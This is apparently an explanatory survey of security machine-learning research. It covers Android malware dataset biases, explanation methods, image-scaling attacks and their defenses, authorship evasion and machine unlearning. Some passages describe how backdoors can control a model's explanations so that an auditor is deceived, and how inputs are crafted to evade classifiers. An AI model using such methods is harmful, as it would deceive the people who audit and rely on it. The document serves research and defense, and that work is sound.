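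Datasets that follow all three rules can still give different results. In *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025; earlier titled *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*), Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, including Arp, Pierazzi and Cavallaro, compared two such datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both cover 2014 to 2018, yet all five detectors in the study, including Drebin, had higher F1 scores on APIGraph, summarised over each test year. Drebin averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent.

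The team traced such gaps to five choices that researchers rarely explain:

- **The date of an app.** Malware authors can fake the creation date stored in an app, and old malware keeps coming back. The team recommends the date on which the app appeared in the store.
- **The training year.** On Transcendent, Drebin beat DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same features, in three of the four train-and-test pairs of years and lost in the last. The team calls this temporal luck and recommends averaging over several splits.
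- **The market.** Drebin scored 0.776 when it trained and tested on Google Play apps, but 0.265 when the test apps came from other markets.
- **The number of scanners.** APIGraph counts an app as malware only if 15 virus scanners flag it, and Transcendent requires four. A high threshold leaves out malware that is hard to recognise.
- **The size of the dataset.** None of the datasets the team surveyed came with a reason for its size.

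Mixing markets had the most striking effect. Drebin scored 0.899 when harmless apps came from one kind of market and malware from another, but only 0.082 when the team swapped the two markets in the test data. The score could not have fallen this far if Drebin had learned what malware does. The result confirms the 2022 finding about play.google.com on a larger scale.

Chow and colleagues then built a new dataset by their own criteria, with 196,450 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. Drebin averaged only 0.43 on it, and the best detector, a newer neural network called HCC, scored 0.46. Android malware detection is therefore far from solved, and ten years of more complicated models have improved little on Drebin's sum of weights, at least on this dataset. The team cautions that a lower score doesn't prove a dataset is more realistic. The dataset's 10% share of malware is also based on an old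 estimate that may no longer hold.

The team surveyed 42 datasets from earlier research and found that 40 broke at least three of its recommendations. The survey started from Drebin's dataset and one other, each with more than 3,000 citations, and both are among the 40. The standard is harsh for Drebin, which dates from 2014, since some of the recommendations are new. Drebin's labeling was close to the current advice, which is to count an app as malware once two scanners flag it.

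### Which explanations to trust

Explanations helped to expose the play.google.com problem, but a neural network doesn't have one weight per feature. Several methods instead try to explain a particular verdict by giving each feature a relevance value. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp, Wressnegger and Rieck, 2019) compared six of these methods on four neural networks: two detectors of Android malware, one of malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker.

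Integrated Gradients, one of the six, starts from an empty input, moves in small steps towards the real one and adds up how strongly the output reacts to each feature on the way. If f is the network's output and the starting point is all zeros, the relevance of feature i in an input x is

rᵢ = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f(αx)/∂xᵢ dα

For a linear classifier, the derivative is always the weight wᵢ, so the formula reduces to rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ, the same explanation Drebin gives. Integrated Gradients extends this to networks where the effect of a feature depends on all the others.

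The team judged explanation methods by six criteria. An explanation should be accurate, so that removing the features it ranks highest changes the network's prediction. It should be sparse, because an analyst can't examine thousands of features. The method should also work for every input, give the same result each time, run quickly and resist manipulation. The table shows averages over the four networks for the criteria with a numerical score.

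| Method | Looks inside the network | Accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between repeated runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| Gradients | yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
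| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

LIME, LEMNA and SHAP treat the network as a black box. They turn features off at random and measure how the output changes. Different random choices give different explanations, and on average fewer than half of the top features were the same in a second run. LEMNA did badly on most criteria even though it was designed for security.

The black-box methods also often fail to explain harmless apps. Switching off features can make malware look harmless but rarely makes a harmless app look malicious, so these methods often have no change to learn from. On a neural network that uses Drebin's features, only 31% of harmless apps produced enough changes for a usable explanation.

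Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, which traces relevance backwards through the network layer by layer. They also found oddities in all four datasets. In Drebin's data, the network treated touchscreen, launcher entry and internet permission together as a sign of a harmless app, though malware often has all three. The features it associated with malware made more sense, such as permission to send text messages.

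### Attacks on explanations

All six methods were poor at resisting manipulation. Outside researchers had already shown several ways to attack them. An attacker can alter an input so that the network misclassifies it while the explanation stays almost the same, or change the explanation without changing the classification. LIME and SHAP are also vulnerable because their randomly altered inputs look unlike real data, so a dishonest supplier can build a model that detects these inputs and returns harmless-looking answers for them. In 2019 it was unclear how well such attacks would carry over from images to apps, where a careless change breaks the program.

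Wressnegger's group in Karlsruhe specialises in this. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) is about backdoors, hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and triggers with a particular mark in the input. These backdoors let the attacker control the model's explanation as well as its verdict. The group has since published *Composite Explanation-Aware Attacks* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) and *Makrut Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hedge, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025). One of its doctoral researchers is now working on such backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's page *Nicolai Neuer*.

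This work limits the usefulness of the 2019 recommendations. Developers can still use Integrated Gradients to find mistakes in a model they trained, but an auditor examining someone else's model has less reason to trust the result, because the supplier may have prepared the model for that examination.

### Arp's work in Vienna

Arp's current project at TU Wien combines work on drift and explanation. The project, *Building Robust and Explainable AI-based Defenses for Computer Security (BREADS)*, runs from September 2024 to September 2030, according to the Vienna Science and Technology Fund. It aims to build detectors that adapt to new threats on their own and explain their decisions in ways users can understand. The detectors' targets include deepfakes and malware written by AI. BREADS also helped fund the study by Chow and colleagues.

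In TU Wien Informatics' *#5QW* interview, Arp says that anyone who builds a malware detector must also think about how attackers will change their malware to get past it. According to TU Wien's summary of a 2025 article by Arp, Quiring, Pierazzi, Cavallaro and others, the team automatically produced thousands of working malicious apps that evade a leading classifier, taking a few minutes per app.

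Two other recent papers continue the work on explanations. In one, from 2025, Arp and colleagues extracted readable rules from a neural network that detects malware. The rules reached an F1 score of 83% on EMBER, a standard malware dataset, and showed that the network often relied on oddities in how a file is built rather than on malicious behavior. This is similar to the problem with touchscreens in Drebin's data.

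In the 2026 paper, Arp and three co-authors applied sparse autoencoders to small models that detect hate speech and deepfakes. Researchers had mostly used the method on large language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list in which only a few entries are active at once. Ideally, each entry stands for something a person can name. The team obtained meaningful concepts, but concluded that the method has serious problems to overcome before security analysts can rely on it.

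## Attacking image scaling and removing data from trained models: Quiring and Warnecke, from 2019

Quiring supported his case for looking beyond the feature space with two studies. In one, a program disguises who wrote a piece of code. In the other, images turn into different images when a computer shrinks them.

### Disguising the author of a program

A classifier can learn to identify programmers by their coding habits, such as preferring one kind of loop to another. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Quiring, Maier and Rieck attacked two such classifiers, one of which used a method that Yamaguchi had helped develop.

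Source code poses the same problem as the wallpaper app, because a vector that would fool the classifier might correspond to code with more opening brackets than closing ones, which no compiler accepts. The team's program therefore edits the code itself. It makes small changes that don't affect what the code does, and uses the classifier's scores to decide which changes to keep.

They tested it on entries by 204 programmers in Google's Code Jam contest. The accuracy of both classifiers fell from over 88% to 1%, and most files needed changes to fewer than five lines. Imitating a specific programmer was harder, but it worked in 77% of attempts against one classifier and 81% against the other. Without any sample of that programmer's code, the rates were 71% and 69%. Fifteen students and professionals tried to tell altered files from originals and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50%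 for guessing.

A programmer could use this to hide their identity, and a malware author could use it to frame somebody else. Quiring and colleagues concluded that the existing methods were unsuitable for practical use. However, the result is best supported for short programs, because the contest files averaged only 74 lines and the team used the contest's tests to check that the altered programs still worked.

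### Why shrinking an image is risky

Most image classifiers accept pictures of only one size. VGG19, a standard test network, takes 224 by 224 pixels, so another program has to shrink a larger photograph first. Xiao, Chen and colleagues were the first to attack this step, in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). They made a picture that looks like a sheep to people but becomes a wolf when shrunk. Baidu's image recognition service labeled it "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. Their attacks also worked on services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent.

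The classifier correctly identifies a wolf, because the scaled picture it receives shows one. An image-scaling attack would therefore work even on a network that no adversarial example could fool. An attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size, and the common options are few enough that the attacker can try them all.

In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues showed why the attack works. A scaling program computes each pixel of the small image from a window of pixels in the large one, using a set of weights called the kernel. It then moves the window by the shrink factor to compute the next pixel. If the window is narrower than that step, the program skips some of the large image's pixels.

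Let β be the shrink factor and σ the width of the kernel, with h and v for the horizontal and vertical directions. The share r of pixels that the program reads is then at most

r ≤ (σₕ σᵥ) / (βₕ βᵥ)

Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, copies one pixel per window, so σ = 1. Shrinking an image by a factor of 10 in each direction gives r ≤ 1/100. For a photograph of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels, about 5 million in total, the program reads only 50,176, one for each pixel of the small image. An attacker who replaces just these pixels controls the whole small image and leaves 99% of the photograph unchanged.

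The same formula shows which other methods are at risk. OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow are the three image libraries that the team examined.

| Scaling method, shrinking by 10 | Kernel width | Share of pixels read, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all three libraries | 1 | 1% |
| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | 4% |
| Bicubic, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 16% |
| Area scaling, all three libraries | 10 | 100% |
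| Bilinear, Pillow | 20 | 100%, with overlapping windows |

The experimental results matched the formula. Quiring and colleagues hid target pictures in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and asked 36 people what they saw. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures when the shrink factor was above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they always noticed the hidden pictures because the attacker had to change so much of the photograph.

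### Two defenses

The simpler defense is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each window with equal weight. But the attacker's pixels remain in the average and can leave enough noise to cause a misclassification, even if the classifier no longer detects the wolf.

The other defense repairs the photograph before scaling. The defender knows which pixels the scaling program will read, so a filter can replace each of them with the median of the pixels around it. For a shrink factor of 10, the filter uses a window of 20 by 20 pixels and leaves out the few other pixels in it that the program will also read. To control one pixel of the small image, the attacker now has to change about half of the 400 pixels in the window instead of just one.

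| Defense | Existing attacks | Attackers who know the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Area scaling | Do not apply to it | Always got the label they wanted, but ruined the photograph every time |
| Median filter | All failed, and the classifier gave the original label for at least 99.6% of the images | Had to change over 40% of the pixels in each window to get the label they wanted, and left clear traces at 20% |

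The filter left the classifier's predictions unchanged for about 99% of unmanipulated images. It is much slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, but almost ten times faster than running VGG19 on the resulting image.

Quiring and colleagues call this a rare success for defenders, and the evidence supports them. Scaling is a short, fully known calculation, so they could work out what an attacker can do, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network. However, they prove that their attack on the median filter makes the fewest possible changes only for windows that don't overlap. The real filter uses overlapping windows, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

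### Detecting the attack

Neither defense detects whether an attack has taken place. This matters to anyone publishing an image dataset or training a model on one, because an attacker can use scaling to hide a backdoor trigger in the training images. Kelly (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, found that participants rarely detected the attack and couldn't reliably pick out the altered images even after learning about it.

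Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, developed two kinds of automatic test. One relies on the regular spacing of the altered pixels. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, and changes at regular intervals make certain frequencies unusually strong. The defender can calculate where these peaks should appear, whereas an earlier method counted peaks anywhere, which works badly because ordinary pictures have them too. The other kind of test works on the pixels directly, for example by repairing the image with a filter like the one above and measuring how much has changed.

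Both kinds of test caught 99% to 100% of the attacks that replaced the whole picture. Of the attacks that hid only a small trigger, the frequency test caught 90% and the pixel test at least 75%. But attackers who knew about the frequency test could evade it, while the pixel test remained effective. The team recommends using both.

### Watermarks, rounding errors and weather

The last part of Quiring's thesis compares classifiers with programs that detect digital watermarks. Both divide a vector space with a boundary, which an attacker can look for by sending many inputs and observing the answers. In his experiments, a defense from watermarking made it harder to copy a model, and a defense from machine learning protected a watermark. Quiring later returned to the subject in Bochum, where he and his colleagues showed in 2025 how to forge image watermarks. Forgery undermines the use of watermarks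 to label AI-generated pictures, because it can cause a real photograph to be mistaken for an AI-generated one.

Rieck's group in Berlin also kept looking for weak points outside the model, including in two 2025 papers that don't directly continue the scaling work. One is about inputs that the same model classifies differently on different computing backends, the libraries that carry out its arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change the result. In standard double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Such differences are normally far too small to matter, but an input very close to a classifier's boundary can fall on different sides of it with different libraries. The other paper shows that attackers can distort AI weather forecasts by altering the observations the forecasts start from.

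### Correcting a model after training

Once a model has been trained on poisoned pictures or private data, cleaning the training set does not fix the model. Retraining on corrected data can be slow, and the original data may no longer exist. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of the data without retraining.

Earlier methods mostly removed whole examples. Sharding, a common one, splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only the models whose parts are affected. This works well for a few deletions, but with 20 parts, deleting 150 randomly placed examples has about a 99% chance of affecting every part. Removing whole examples can also discard useful data. A celebrity's leaked address may appear in thousands of posts, and deleting those posts would also remove everything else in them.

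Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, instead correct only the part of each example that is wrong. They presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2023, with Wressnegger and Rieck as co-authors. If θ* stands for the trained model's parameters, Z for the affected examples and Z̃ for their corrected versions, the new parameters are

θ = θ* + U(Z, Z̃)

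The update U depends on how strongly the old and new examples pull on the parameters. The loss ℓ measures the model's error on one example, and its gradient ∇ℓ shows how the error changes with each parameter. The difference in pull is

G = Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

where the first sum runs over Z̃ and the second over Z. There are two versions of the update:

- **First-order:** U = −τG. The constant τ sets the size of the step, and someone has to choose it by checking whether the unwanted data is gone.
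- **Second-order:** U = −H⁻¹G. The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the total loss and describes its curvature, so the formula sets the size of the step by itself.

The second-order version comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would change if some training data changed.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and is fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with the loss ½(z − θ)². The best value is their mean, θ* = 5. Suppose the 9 should have been a 3. The gradient for a number z is θ − z, so G = (5 − 3) − (5 − 9) = 6. Each number adds 1 to the curvature, so H = 3 and U = −6/3 = −2. The new parameter is 3, the same value that retraining on 2, 4 and 3 would give. A first-order update with τ = 0.1 would give 4.4.

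The match is exact because the correction doesn't change the curvature. If the 9 is deleted instead and H is still computed from all three numbers, the update gives 3.67 rather than 3, the mean of 2 and 4. For most models the curvature also varies with θ, so the update is only an approximation.

### A guarantee for simple models

Warnecke and colleagues can bound the error of this approximation if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and its derivatives don't change too abruptly. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, meets these conditions. The team adds random noise during training to hide the remaining difference between unlearning and retraining. The result is ε-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

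e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearning gives a model in T) / P(retraining gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10.5%, so an observer who sees only the final model learns very little about which method produced it. The experiments used this value with a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small extra deviation.

The more features the team removed, the more noise they needed to maintain the guarantee, and the less accurate the classifier became. The second-order update stayed close to retraining for up to 60 features, while most of the other methods lost accuracy at 20 or fewer.

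### Results against retraining and sharding

The team tested the method by removing web addresses from a linear classifier of Android malware, a telephone number from a small text generator, and the effect of deliberately swapped labels from an image classifier. They compared it with other methods, including fine-tuning, which continues training on the corrected data.

| Method | Time to remove 100 malware features | Telephone number | Time to correct swapped labels |
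|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 6.82 s | Gone | Over 15 minutes |
| Sharding | 1.51 s | Gone, but the text is poor | No faster than retraining |
| Fine-tuning | 1.03 s | Attackers can still extract it | About 10 s |
| First-order update | 0.02 s | Gone | About 10 s |
| Second-order update | 0.63 s | Gone | 20.8 s |

The text generator had learned from *Alice in Wonderland*, into which the team had inserted a sentence with a made-up telephone number. To test whether the number was gone, they used a measure called exposure:

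exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the secret)

The secret's rank is its position when all possible sequences are sorted by how likely the model is to produce them. With 1,024 possible sequences, exposure ranges from 10 for the most likely to 0 for the least likely. After either update, the secret's exposure was below 0.001. One corrected model completed the sentence as "My telephone number is mad!"

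This experiment is the best evidence for the method, because fine-tuning failed and sharding saved no time. The first-order update's speedup over retraining is less clear. The paper reports a factor of about a thousand, but Warnecke and colleagues give "up to 100×" in their conference slides.

The image experiment provides weaker support. Both updates nearly restored the original accuracy after 2,500 labels were swapped, but so did fine-tuning, which needs no new theory. With 10,000 swapped labels, none of the three was good enough. Sharding worked for any number of swapped labels because it retrained every part, but it had the lowest accuracy throughout.

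### Doubts about deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi had already criticised influence functions in "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" (2021), which Warnecke and colleagues cite. The derivation of the second-order update gives some reasons for concern. It starts from a tiny change in the weight of an example, then applies the result to a complete replacement, and it assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss. Neither assumption does any harm in the example with three numbers, but a deep network's loss has many low points, and H may not have an inverse.

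The team acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't cover such networks, and that users need a separate test of whether the data is gone. Exposure provides one for telephone numbers, but other kinds of data may have no equivalent. In the slides, the team suggests updating only a network's final layers, as it did in the image experiment. That could restore the guarantee for those layers, but it wouldn't remove anything stored in the earlier ones.

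According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023), the method can remove features only from tabular data and has no effective solution for image features. The point about images is fair, because the image experiment corrected labels and did not change any images. The claim that the method works only on tables is too strict, since the telephone number was part of running text.

Removing data from a large language model is much harder, so the method's success with one repeated sentence is little reason to expect it to work on a modern chatbot. The text generator had 3.3 million parameters and was trained on one novel, whereas a large language model has billions of parameters and is trained on a vast amount of text, in which the same fact may appear in many different wordings. Warnecke and colleagues also write that their method cannot correct millions of examples, and that someone has to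 find the unwanted data first.

Even when unlearning works, the user who requested it can't see whether the company did it. In Eisenhofer's work on verifiable unlearning, published in 2025, the company must supply a cryptographic proof that it removed the data, which the user can check without seeing the model or anyone else's data. The proof applies only to the model it was made for, and the company could still keep a copy of the old one.
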